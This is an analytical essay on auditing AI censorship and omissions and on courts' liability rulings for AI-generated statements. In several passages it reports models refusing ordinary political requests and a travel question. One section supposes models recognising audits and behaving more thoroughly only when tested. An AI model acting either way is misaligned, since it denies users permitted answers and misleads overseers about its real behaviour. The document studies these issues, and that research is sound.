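Where a product displays its reasoning, an auditor can compare it with the answer. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek's R1 in Mandarin to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed. On 12 topics they got neither reasoning nor an answer, only an error reading "Content Exists Risk" (four times) or an empty reply (eight times). On another 72, about 11%, the reasoning used words from the topic but the answer used none of them. Neither result occurred with 20 harmless topics. The measure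 is crude, since an answer that paraphrased the topic would count as omitting it. But if an assistant's reasoning mentioned the road contract and its answer did not, missing training data is unlikely to be the cause. The cause could be the tuning or some later component, and Qiu and colleagues note that DeepSeek doesn't say in its technical report whether anything intervenes between the reasoning and the answer.

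Rewording a question shows whether the result depends on a particular string of letters. ChatGPT's David Mayer filter reacted to the name, whatever the conversation was about. Caution learned in tuning should depend more on the subject, so it should appear whether the reader asks about accusations, controversies or the audit. An outsider can also keep the wording and change only the name. If the assistant reports comparable allegations against five other mayors but not against Calder, general caution is a poor explanation, and the cause is more likely specific to her, such as a filter on her name or a gap in the data.

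Asking a question in another language can help identify training data as the cause, because a model draws most heavily on text in the language of the question. Noels and colleagues cite earlier research in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when the questions were in Simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, but not in Traditional Chinese. Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, use "censorship bias" to mean the bias a model learns from text that has already been through a censor. A filter that covered only Simplified Chinese would produce the same pattern, but Western companies have no obvious reason to build one.

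Comparing a company's app with the developer interface that other businesses use can show whether something in the app affects the answers. The Mayer block affected only the app, which suggested that the model's weights were not the cause. If the app and the interface behave alike, an auditor learns less, because companies can filter the interface too. Qiu and colleagues, for example, got their four error messages through DeepSeek's developer interface.

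The cleanest comparison is between a hosted service and the same weights run on the auditor's own computer, without the company's filters. Naseh and colleagues found that R1 still refused when they ran it themselves, so at least some of the censorship is in the weights. We can't estimate how often R1 refuses from their collection, though, because they kept only prompts that triggered a refusal or recitation.

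Comparing an online model with a copy run locally can mislead outsiders about why the online one refuses a question. Fortune (2025) found that a version of R1 on a laptop answered questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre that the online service refused. But the laptop version was a much smaller model, made by training another company's model on what R1 had learned, so the difference might lie in the weights rather than in a filter. Results also don't carry over from one model to the next. When the blog Interconnected ran the older DeepSeek-V2 locally, the model answered a question about 1989 without reservation.

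Versions of one model differ in fewer ways than models from two companies do. The China Media Project (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that the R1 update of May 2025 was the most strictly controlled version DeepSeek had released, with template answers on sensitive questions about China. This makes it less likely that the restrictions are entirely an accident of the original training data. But an update can change the data, the tuning and the filters at once.

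Unlike all these tests, published system prompts and behaviour documents can show that somebody chose a rule. But models don't always follow their rules, so an answer that fits the document may have another cause, and one that conflicts with it may simply be a failure to follow it. A rule can also exist without appearing in a published prompt. The line that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts was missing from the company's published prompts.

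### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the reader asks the newspaper's assistant directly about the road contract, and each time it gives the same stock reply that it can't discuss the matter. The audit story appears in the list of sources, so the search tool isn't the cause. The remaining possible causes are the system prompt, the weights and a filter. The probabilities below are illustrative.

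| | System prompt | Weights | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| Chance of identical stock wording | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Probability after seeing it | 17% | 7% | 76% |
| Chance that the wording is absent through the developer interface | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| Probability after both tests | 16% | 0.5% | 83% |

The method is Bayes' rule. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the stock wording gives 0.06 for the system prompt, 0.025 for the weights and 0.27 for the filter. Dividing each by their total, 0.355, gives the third row.

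The reader then finds out which model the newspaper rents, sends it the same question through the developer's interface, and does not get the stock sentence. If the sentence came from the weights, it should have appeared there too, so the probability of its absence is set at 0.05. If it came from the newspaper's system prompt or a filter on its service, it would probably be missing. Repeating the calculation from the third row gives the last row.

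The interface test has almost ruled out the weights as the cause, but it hardly helps distinguish the filter from the system prompt, because both would produce the same result with similar probability (0.8 and 0.7). Repeating it would add little. Comparing Peter Calder's name with a similar politician's might distinguish them better, since the lawyers' line in the system prompt covers every politician, while a filter may cover only Calder.

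The conclusion also depends on the input figures. The 0.05 probability of seeing stock wording if the weights were the cause would be far too low for a model like R1. If it is raised to 0.5, the stock wording alone leaves the filter at 47% and the weights at 43%. The interface test then brings the filter back to 80%. The conclusion therefore rests mostly on the comparison between services, and someone who had relied on the wording alone could easily have blamed the wrong company.

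The cause of the original answer about Calder was even harder to determine, because the answer contained no stock sentence. Based on the figures in the table, varied wording would raise the probability that the weights were the cause to 74%. But the 0.9 figure assumes that a filter leaves a visible notice, and a filter that silently deleted one sentence would leave none.

Even an 83% probability that a particular layer caused a block does not show that anyone wanted the block, because it may be a mistake. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves, for an idealised model, that no filter can correctly apply certain rules about meaning. The reader needs documents or witnesses to learn whether anyone chose the result.

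### Testing rival explanations for Chinese censorship

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu tried to find out whether government regulation explains why Chinese models refuse so many political questions. They asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, generally 100 times each. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time.

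Training data could explain why Chinese models refuse sensitive questions more often than American models, even without any policy, because decades of censorship have removed a great deal from the Chinese internet. If the data were the whole cause, refusals should fall sharply when the questions are in English. They fell, but the gap between the languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Another possible explanation is that Chinese companies might have less money or different customers. But then their models should also do worse on harmless questions, and the gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on the 30 less sensitive topics.

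ChatGLM, the least restrictive of the Chinese models, was also the only one whose tested version predated China's rules on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. One model is too few to show that the rules caused the difference, and Pan and Xu, who make no causal claim, point out that ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness. They tested the models through developer interfaces, so they may have missed filters in the apps, where their manual checks found whole conversations shut down.

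The Chinese case is unusual because the documents are so explicit. The 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and companies to pass a security assessment before they offer certain services to the public. In 2025, the regulator reported on a campaign in which, by its account, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their blocking of politically sensitive content. These documents are much better evidence of choice than any refusal rate, and they show companies carrying out one policy in at least two layers, data selection and content blocking. The campaign can't explain BaiChuan's 60% refusal rate, though, because Pan and Xu tested a version from 2023.

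Even when a policy is known, a particular refusal may be unintended. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Presumably no official wanted to stop tourists from getting this advice.

### State media in the training data

A government can also affect a model's answers without giving its developer any orders, by filling the internet with text that the developer then collects. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) make the most thorough attempt so far to establish a cause of this kind. They acknowledge that none of their six studies could do so alone.

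Researchers searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for documents that shared long runs of words with articles scripted or selected by the Chinese state. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%, which is 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3% to 24%.

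OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so researchers tested whether the companies' models had memorised text from state media. A model that can finish a distinctive phrase has probably seen it in training. The researchers gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of them, at least as high a rate as for ordinary phrases from the Chinese web.

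A text can be in a model's training data without affecting its answers, so Waight and colleagues tested the effect by giving further training to Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published and which had been trained on little Chinese text. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80% of the time. They also trained copies on either other state-controlled news about the same events or random Chinese web pages. Both made the answers more favourable, but less so than the scripted articles. Without these comparisons, training on any Chinese text might have explained the result.

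They then looked for the same pattern in commercial models by asking identical questions in Chinese and English. Nine human judges, who did not know which answer was which, found GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, the figure was about 50%, as expected by chance. With another model as judge, the figure for questions about China was 69% for Claude Sonnet, 88% for Claude Opus and 84% for GPT-4o. Across 37 countries whose language is spoken mainly within their borders, models tended to be more favourable to the government in the local language where the press was less free.

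The evidence is weakest when extended from Llama to the commercial models, because nobody outside OpenAI can retrain GPT-4o without the state media and see what changes. Tuning by Chinese-speaking raters might also produce a difference between languages, though it would be odd if that happened in every country with a controlled press. The evidence makes training data the best explanation of the general pattern, but it can't show why one particular answer praised Xi Jinping.

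The problem is probably worse in smaller languages, which have less other text to balance the official version. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, reports that state media's share of web data is as high as 17.8% for Uyghur.

On this evidence, the developer is like a newspaper that reprints agency copy without knowing who wrote it. The model could favour Beijing without anyone at OpenAI having chosen that. Officials in Beijing chose the words, but most of them were presumably thinking of newspaper readers, not AI models.

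### Differences between developers

If models from different companies treat the same request differently, what they share can't be the whole cause. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) made this comparison across ten models from six companies. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked the models for material such as protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten countries, five of which actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. It repeated each prompt five times and analysed 13,524 responses. On average, the models refused 34% of requests for critical material about the five restrictive countries and 14% about the other five.

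The study's design removes several possible causes. The researchers reached the models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, switched off the optional content filters and used the same short system prompt throughout. All the questions were in English and came from Australia. This makes the weights the most likely source of the behavior, but the Board says it cannot determine the cause, which could be the training data, the tuning, deliberate restrictions or a combination.

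Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that a version of Claude Sonnet refused all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping and produced all five against Donald Trump. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused all five flyers about the king of Cambodia, while Google's Gemini 3 Flash refused no critical material about anyone. The Board notes that all six companies tell their users to obey local laws. Since that rule covers both models that refused many requests and models that refused none, it can't by itself explain the refusals.

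A model might also have refused because it was trained to protect users. The flyer prompt began by saying that there was a protest in the country concerned, where the user could go to prison for handing out the flyer. When models advised against protesting in restrictive countries, they often mentioned safety and legal risks. Training to protect users and training to defer to censors would produce much the same refusals, and, as the Board warns, the models' stated reasons are not a reliable guide. One could test whether concern for the user explains the refusals by stating in the prompt that the user lives in Australia and wants the flyer for a protest there.

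Noels and colleagues come closer to the Calder case, because they studied omissions as well as refusals. They used 156,486 answers to the request "Tell me about" a political figure, from 14 Western, Chinese and Russian models in the six official UN languages. An answer counted as an omission if it left out an achievement or a wrong that most of the other models mentioned. Censorship in this sense appeared everywhere, but it mostly concerned figures from the developer's own country or region. One would expect this if developers respond to domestic laws and sensitivities. Noels and colleagues use "censorship" without implying intent, which is often impossible to assess.

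Their method would not have caught the missing road contract. They included only people with a Wikipedia article in all six languages, which presumably excludes most mayors. More seriously, comparing models with one another can't reveal what they all leave out. If every developer's raters disliked accusations against named people, the omission would look normal. For a local allegation, the auditor needs an independent list of what a good answer would contain, and the newspaper's archive is an obvious source.

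Outsiders can't learn much from companies' own scores for political balance either. Osmonbekov reports that Claude scored 94% for even-handedness on Anthropic's own evaluation. A model could score that high and still refuse the flyers, because the score depends on which questions the test includes.

### What inside access adds

An insider can change one component and see whether the answers change. If the newspaper deletes the lawyers' line and the contract reappears in nineteen answers out of twenty, the line was the cause. The AI company can check its filter's log or run the same question without the filter. It can also compare copies of the model saved at different stages. If the copy from before tuning mentions the contract and the final one doesn't, the tuning caused the omission, and the company can compare copies saved during tuning to find when the omission began.

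Removing one component can mislead when two causes are each sufficient. Suppose the lawyers' line and the tuning would each have kept the contract out. The newspaper deletes its line, the contract is still omitted, and everyone concludes that the line wasn't the cause. The company then tests a retuned model with the line still in place, gets the same result, and concludes that the tuning wasn't the cause either. Only removing both would show what happened, and that requires cooperation between two companies that may each prefer to blame the other.

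A researcher with access to the training data can trace an output to documents, as Waight and colleagues did with CulturaX. Only 12% of the state-media matches came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other pages, so a developer who had excluded official websites would have kept most of the text. A match shows only that the model could have learned a phrase from a document. Proving that it did would require retraining the model without the document, which is far too expensive to do for every complaint. Waight and colleagues also cite research suggesting that removing a particular influence after training tends to damage the model.

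Tracing works worst for omissions, because there is no phrase to look up. The developer has to search the corpus for what the model should have included, such as the county auditor's report. If the report is there, missing data is probably not the cause. If it isn't, the developer needs records of how the corpus was built to find out whether anyone excluded the report on purpose.

People with inside access can locate a filter or a prompt very reliably and identify the stage of training fairly reliably, but they often struggle to find the training documents responsible. Their experiments can't show what anyone intended, but the guidelines for raters, the request that put a name on a list, and the messages between the lawyers and the product team can, if someone has kept them.

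### Models that recognise tests

These tests are reliable only if the product answers an auditor's questions as it would anyone else's. Models can sometimes recognise a test from its wording, and may then behave differently. A long series of identical requests about forty leaders and institutions doesn't look much like a reader's question about the mayor. If a model has learned to be especially thorough whenever a question looks like a check on political balance, auditors will find the road contract mentioned in every answer, while ordinary readers still won't be told about it.

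Using real questions reduces the risk. Waight and colleagues repeated their comparison of Chinese and English answers with 822 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT and 130 from Chinese question-and-answer sites. The Chinese answers were again more favourable to China's leaders and institutions. The newspaper could do the same with questions from its own log, after removing anything that identifies readers. If auditors publish their prompts, a developer can train on them, deliberately or not. Pan and Xu offer their 145 questions as a benchmark but advise other researchers to update them.

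If a model can recognize when it is being tested, comparisons between versions also become less reliable, including a company's internal ones. If an old model omits the contract in a third of test answers and its successor omits it in almost none, the developer may have fixed the habit, or the successor may just be better at recognizing the test. A sample of the answers that real readers received would help to show which happened, and the newspaper already has those answers in its log.

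## Whether the output is the company's own statement

A court can sometimes decide who must stop giving an answer without knowing which layer caused it. In both Germany and the United States, that decision depends a lot on whether the company made the statement itself or only passed on someone else's.

### Why platform law separates carrying from speaking

Suppose one of Ruth Calder's opponents sends every household a leaflet falsely saying that she has been to prison. The opponent has accused her, and the postal service has only delivered the accusation. If the local newspaper repeats the claim in an editorial, the newspaper has accused her too. If a reader posts the claim as a comment on a website, the website's owner is somewhere between the postal service and the newspaper, because the owner didn't write the comment but can delete it.

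Laws on online platforms usually protect a website's owner from liability for users' posts, because nobody can check millions of posts before they appear and the victim can still sue the person who wrote the post. A platform that had to pay for every false post would also probably delete anything risky, including true accusations against mayors. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a company that hosts other people's content is generally not liable for it unless it knows the content is illegal and fails to act.

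These reasons are much weaker when the company's own product writes the text. According to the German law firm SKW Schwarz, once courts treat an AI output as the provider's own statement, the provider is in principle liable as if it had written the text, and the special protections for hosts and search engines have limited application, if any. AI answers are hard to classify because they draw on other people's pages but contain sentences that none of those people wrote.

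### The Munich judgment on AI Overviews

On 20 January 2026, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop together with *Betrugsmasche* (scam), a word that Google's autocomplete suggests after the shop's name. Google showed an AI Overview, an answer written by its AI. The overview began with "Yes" and said the company was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps, listed the features of the supposed scam and advised readers what to do about it.

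The publisher and its subsidiary complained on 2 February by letter and email. Google replied that it could not process complaints at that email address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A similar overview was still appearing on 10 February. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

In a judgment of 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court (*Landgericht*, or LG) granted an interim injunction forbidding Google to repeat most of the claims (LG München I, 2026, case number 26 O 869/26). Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

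German law distinguishes direct interferers, who infringe another's rights by their own conduct, from indirect interferers, who contribute to someone else's infringement. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, explains that German courts have long treated ordinary search engines as indirect interferers, liable only after someone has notified them of an obvious infringement. A search engine becomes a direct interferer if it makes the content its own. The test is whether a sensible average user, considering all the circumstances, would think that the company had visibly taken responsibility for the content. Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, has told other courts to be cautious about finding that a company has done so.

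Google argued that it was an indirect interferer at most. It said that the overview automatically displayed information from other people's websites, and that the publishers' complaint had not shown an obvious infringement. Google also pointed to bad reviews of the publisher on rating sites, and said there was nothing left to forbid because the text no longer appeared.

The court began with the wording. In a list of links, the words come from the linked pages, but the overview answered the query with "Yes" and arranged its material under headings that none of the pages used. The overview therefore evaluated the search results as well as displaying them.

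The court put more weight on claims that were in none of the linked sources. No linked page connected the publishers with the disreputable companies that the overview named. The overview's first source was a law firm's warning about a different business, and it didn't mention the publishers. The court concluded that these claims were Google's own statements.

The court attributed the statements in the overview to Google, although an AI had written them, because Google had introduced the AI and offered it to users, and only Google had influence over the algorithms. Google can't determine every sentence, but the argument is convincing as a comparison between Google and everyone else involved. Neither the owners of the linked websites nor the person searching could change how the overview combined the pages.

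### The search and autocomplete precedents

Two rulings of the Federal Court of Justice seemed to favour Google. In 2018, the court decided that a search engine need not check whether pages are lawful before listing them. It reasoned that people can't make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that a general duty to check would threaten search engines' existence. A search engine also usually has no contact with the people who wrote the pages, so it can't investigate what they wrote.

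The Munich court thought that neither point applied to AI Overviews. Google can check an overview without contacting anyone, by comparing it with the pages it is based on. People can also manage without overviews, because the list of links already makes the large volume of data usable. At the hearing, Google suggested that liability would make it impossible to use AI in search, but offered no evidence.

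The Federal Court of Justice's 2013 ruling on autocomplete was harder to distinguish. The court had accepted that a search engine is in principle responsible for its suggestions because its own program produces them, but the company usually had to act only once it knew of a possible infringement. The Munich court replied that an overview goes well beyond autocomplete because it answers a question, while autocomplete only suggests one. This explains why an overview is more clearly a statement, but not why a company should be liable for it before anyone complains.

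The court said that one might consider requiring Google to check an overview only after a complaint, but it didn't have to decide this because the publishers had complained both by email and through the form. It did refuse to limit the duty to obvious infringements. *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), by the intellectual property law firm Grünecker, suggests that this duty to check after a complaint may matter more to search companies than whose statement the overview was.

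Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links themselves. The court compared overviews with newspaper front pages. German publishers are liable for a front-page claim that readers can understand on its own, even if the article inside corrects it, because many people never open the paper. An overview also reads as a complete answer, and this one contained no warning that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

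Checking is also harder than Google implied. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) cites an analysis by the start-up Oumi, which found that 91% of overviews written with Google's Gemini 3 model were correct. The linked sources did not support 56% of those correct overviews.

The court's last reason was probably its best. If Google were liable only for obvious infringements, the publishers might have had no one to sue. They couldn't sue the owners of the linked websites, because those owners had never accused them of anything, and Google could have ignored any false statement that took some work to disprove. Search engines are usually protected because someone else is presumed to have written the false statement, but in this case no one else had written it.

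### An injunction without fault

The publishers' claim rested on section 1004 of the German Civil Code, which was written to protect property but courts also apply to reputations. Under it, if water from a neighbour's pipe runs into your cellar, you can demand that the neighbour stop it without proving carelessness. The Munich court noted that an interferer's liability likewise doesn't depend on fault.

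The court therefore did not need to determine which layer caused the error. The search tool may have fetched an article about the wrong company, the model may have confused two names, or tuning may have made it too likely to answer "Yes". Google had no reason to argue that the result was an accident, because that would not have been a defence. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* did not need to determine the cause of the error either.

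However, an injunction only stops the statement. To recover lost sales, the publishers would generally have to show that Google had acted intentionally or negligently, which would make its testing and its knowledge of earlier mistakes relevant. German courts also require fault before they fine someone for breaching an injunction. Overviews vary from one search to the next, and the Munich court thought the old claims might reappear. If they do, Google could argue that it had taken every reasonable precaution, and a court might have to examine the layers after all.

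Google was both the developer and the deployer, so the court didn't have to choose between them. In the Calder case, the newspaper fits half of the court's reasoning because it introduced the assistant and offers it to readers, while the AI company fits the other half because it has most of the influence over the algorithms. A consumer case suggests that the deployer can be sued. In a judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer advice centre for North Rhine-Westphalia, a registered association sued a cosmetic clinic over statements by the chatbot on the clinic's website. This is apparently the case that the Hamm Higher Regional Court decided on 12 May 2026. Vetrugno reports that the Hamm court based a similar duty on unfair-competition law. A German court would probably start with the newspaper too, because readers see its name on the assistant, but the Munich court's reasoning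 doesn't rule out a claim against the AI company as well.

### Berlin disagrees, and Aachen follows Munich

Four days after the Munich judgment, LG Berlin II (2026) described the same technology very differently. A perfume company had objected that AI Overviews and Google's AI Mode, a search feature that answers questions and follow-ups, listed cheap imitations of its brands. The company argued that Google trained the AI, decided which websites to index and controlled the output through its own technical and editorial rules.

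The Berlin court rejected the claim. It held that Google neither steered the content of these texts nor presented them as its own. In the court's view, their content depended on which third-party information matched the user's query, according to patterns the AI had recognised, and users would understand that Google had merely created a new format for search results.

The two outcomes may be compatible, because the courts applied different laws. The perfume company relied mainly on EU trade mark law, which forbids using someone else's mark in one's own commercial communication. The Berlin court therefore asked whether users would connect Google's business with the imitation perfumes, and hardly anyone would. Google's overviews in the perfume case also summarised comparisons that other websites had made, whereas some of the claims about the Munich publishers appeared in no source.

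But the Berlin court's descriptions of what Google does are hard to reconcile. The court said that Google has no influence on the choice of sources and that the result depends exclusively on what third parties have published. Yet in the same judgment it mentioned that the AI follows instructions for summarising web pages, which somebody must have written or at least approved. The claim that Google has no influence is more plausible if it means only that Google did not favour its advertisers, since the perfume company had offered no evidence that it did.

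Grünecker leans towards the Berlin approach. It points out that search engines have always ranked and organised information automatically, and that it is an open question whether putting the results into sentences should make the provider responsible for them. Grünecker also warns that treating every answer as the provider's statement could encourage overly restrictive moderation. This is a serious worry in the Calder case, where caution about accusations may have kept the road contract out.

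Grünecker finds further support in the EU's code of practice on transparency, which doesn't treat everything a model produces as authored by its provider. This evidence is weaker because the code is about labelling and doesn't settle liability.

A third court has since followed Munich. In August 2026, a senior doctor learned from a colleague what Google's AI Mode produced for his name and the word *Freistellung* (suspension from work). According to *Google haftet für KI-Falschaussagen* (Schebitz, 2026), the text said that he had harassed his secretary on a business trip, lost his job and received a suspended sentence for sexual coercion. The AI had apparently attached his name to information about another former senior employee of the same hospital. The newspaper articles it linked as sources didn't name the doctor.

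The doctor wrote to Google the same day, and Google said it would take no action. A lawyer's letter didn't help either. On 24 September, the Aachen Regional Court forbade the statements (8 O 268/26). Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, reports that the court expressly relied on the Munich judgment and on Google's knowledge of the error. The court remarked that Google could have discovered the mistake by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI. Google had ignored or rejected complaints in both cases, so neither case settles whether it is liable for a false answer that nobody has reported.

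Vetrugno sees German courts converging, citing Frankfurt and Hamburg as well as Munich and Hamm. But he doesn't discuss the Berlin judgment, and by his own account the Frankfurt court accepted such liability only in principle. Google told The Decoder that the Munich ruling was "not yet final", and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported on 12 June that the company would appeal. News reports up to early December mention no decision on that appeal. Interim injunction cases can't reach the Federal Court of Justice, so that court will probably first consider the question in the Hamm case, which can still be appealed.

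### Section 230 and the authorship of an advertisement

In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) gives online services immunity by barring anyone from treating them as the "publisher or speaker" of information from another "information content provider". That term covers anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing the information. A company that is one of two creators of a text therefore has no immunity for it.

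Courts often ask whether the company contributed materially to whatever makes the content unlawful. A website does so if it adds a libel to a user's comment, but not if it only corrects the spelling in a comment that was already libellous. *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, compares a neutral platform to the owner of a pipe, who isn't responsible for the quality of the water. That comparison may not hold for generative AI, because the company's own system produces some of the content.

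Judge Richard Seeborg, of the federal trial court for Northern California, decided two cases on this question on 24 March 2026. In both, scammers had used advertisements on Facebook and Instagram to drive up the price of Chinese penny stocks, and their victims sued Meta, which owns both platforms. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, on law professor Eric Goldman's blog, quotes both decisions at length.

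In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs said the scammers had used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that generates new text and images for an advertiser's message. Judge Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced the language without the scammers' input, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". He therefore refused to dismiss the case under Section 230.

The plaintiffs in *Suddeth v. Meta* complained instead that Meta's algorithms had amplified the advertisements, which used the plaintiffs' likenesses and falsely claimed that they endorsed the investments. Seeborg held that the scammers alone had chosen this content and that Meta had only supplied neutral tools for spreading it. He dismissed the case because Section 230 protected Meta.

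The two cases had the same judge, company and type of fraud, and differed mainly in whether the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI had written some of the words. But the *Bouck* decision rested on allegations, which a judge must accept as true at that stage, so Seeborg did not find that Meta's tool had written anything false.

Judge Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* on 11 June for another reason, so he never resolved that question. The Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act, a federal law of 1998, blocks many state-law claims about false statements that lead people to buy securities. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped to create the false advertisements. Seeborg reasoned that, if so, their case was about false statements by Meta, and the 1998 act barred it. If Meta's statements hadn't influenced their decision to buy, they would lose anyway. Another judge agreed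 with him in two similar cases in July.

The dismissal left the March reasoning on Section 230 intact, but it is one trial judge's view, which other courts don't have to follow. Even without the immunity, a company is liable only if the plaintiff proves the underlying claim, which in defamation normally includes some degree of fault.

Amplification is not protected from liability everywhere. Crowell & Moring contrast two federal appeals court rulings. In 2019, one court held that Section 230 protected Facebook when its algorithms suggested Hamas content to users. In 2024, another held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok when it recommended a dangerous "Blackout Challenge" video to a child. Courts have not yet settled how the immunity applies to AI features that summarise other people's writing.

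### From a quotation to a refusal

Suppose a blogger falsely writes that Ruth Calder took a bribe from a builder, and an AI company's own assistant finds the post.

If the assistant quotes the sentence verbatim and links to the blog, it does little more than pass the sentence on. Eric Goldman's blog suggests that, on one reading of *Bouck*, Section 230 doesn't cover new material from a model but might still cover verbatim copies. Under the Munich reasoning, the quotation would probably count as similar to the short preview under an ordinary search result. But if the blogger's next sentence called the story a rumour, leaving it out makes the accusation more definite than the blogger made it. Under American law, selecting from other people's content is normally part of publishing it, so the company would probably keep its immunity even though it made a bad editorial decision.

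If the assistant writes that "a local blog accuses Calder of taking a bribe", it is repeating the blog's accusation in new words. On a broad reading of *Bouck*, the new words make the summary the company's creation. On a narrower reading, the company is responsible only if it contributed to the falsehood, and here the blogger supplied all of it. The Munich court took the broad view of some claims that might have come from customer reviews. It held that Google had adopted them by putting them into sentences that weren't in the reviews. The narrow view seems fairer to a summary that names its source and keeps any doubts the source expressed. But if the assistant writes "Yes, Calder took a bribe", the company's product presents the accusation as true, even if it adds a link at the end.

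A false synthesis is the easiest kind of output to attribute to the company. Suppose the assistant combines the county auditor's report with an article about another mayor's conviction and says that Ruth Calder went to prison. Both sources are accurate, but the claim about Calder is false. Essentially the same thing happened to the Munich publishers and the doctor in Aachen. Section 230 would also be a poor defence, because no other "information content provider" supplied that claim.

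The road contract is a much harder case. Everything in the newspaper assistant's answer is accurate, though one could argue that it implies there are no other accusations. The Munich court's ruling suggests that this argument would be hard to sustain. The court refused the publishers' request to forbid the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way. The overviews had not contained this claim, although readers might have inferred it. The court held that it could forbid an implied claim only if it was a claim of fact that readers were compelled to infer.

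An answer beginning "Calder has faced two accusations" might meet that standard, but one beginning "Accusations against Calder include" would not. It would be strange if the newspaper's responsibility for omitting the contract depended on which phrase the answer used. The German claim also protects the person or company that a statement harms, but here Calder benefits from the omission and the reader has no reputation at stake.

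Under Section 230, the result could depend on how the complaint is described. A complaint that the assistant failed to pass on the auditor's allegation resembles an objection to a platform's choice not to show a certain post, which the law usually protects. But the complaint could also be that the same four sentences are the company's own misleadingly incomplete summary, a text it helped to create. The usual question of who supplied the information doesn't help, because the complaint is about information that was left out.

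A refusal such as "I can't discuss Ruth Calder" is plainly the company's own statement, because nobody else wrote it. But this hardly matters, because the statement may well be true and the reader isn't objecting to what it says. The reader wanted an answer, and neither the German claim nor Section 230 gives anyone a right to one. Section 230 does protect good-faith efforts to moderate objectionable content, but Congress was thinking of websites that remove other people's posts. How that protection would apply to a company that stops its own model from writing something is unclear.

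The reason for an output also matters more when the AI omits something or refuses to answer. The Munich court could judge a false claim without knowing why the AI had made it, because no reason would have made the claim acceptable. But an AI might leave out an allegation for a good reason, such as a court having found it baseless, or a bad one, such as a complaint from the mayor's brother. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court recommended, won't reveal an allegation that the search tool never passed on.

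## Whether a model's choices are the company's protected speech

If an assistant's words are the company's own, the company may be liable for them, but it may also have a right to choose them. Suppose Ruth Calder's state passes a law requiring any assistant that answers questions about a public official to mention the findings of official auditors. The newspaper and the AI company could both object under the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to interfere with speech. Their objection would be strongest if leaving out the road contract expressed somebody's editorial judgement. Companies would then have a reason to say such an omission was deliberate, even if they would normally call it an accident.

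### Moody v. NetChoice

In 2021, Texas passed a law barring the largest social media platforms from removing, demoting or labeling posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida passed a similar law. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Facebook and YouTube, challenged both. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court's majority that Texas was unlikely to succeed in enforcing its law against Facebook's and YouTube's main feeds.

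Kagan relied on cases about older media. In 1974, the court had struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised, because deciding what goes into a newspaper is the editor's job. In 1995, it had allowed the organisers of a St Patrick's Day parade to exclude a gay and lesbian group, even though the organisers let in nearly everyone else. In both cases, the court treated selecting and arranging other people's messages as expression. But it had allowed the government to make law schools admit military recruiters, because the schools were not expressing anything when they hosted job interviews.

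Facebook and YouTube publish standards that list the kinds of post they disfavour, and write algorithms to apply those standards. Kagan concluded that the resulting feeds express the companies' judgements about what is worth showing, even though other people wrote the posts and nobody thinks Facebook agrees with every post. The government may not override those judgements just to get what it considers a better balance of opinion.

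The court still sent both cases back, because NetChoice had challenged the laws as a whole and the lower courts had considered little beyond the main feeds. Kagan also said in a footnote that the court was not dealing with algorithms that "respond solely to how users act online", without regard to any company standards. The ruling therefore protects feeds that carry out a company's policy but doesn't decide whether other feeds are protected.

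### Justice Barrett's three algorithms

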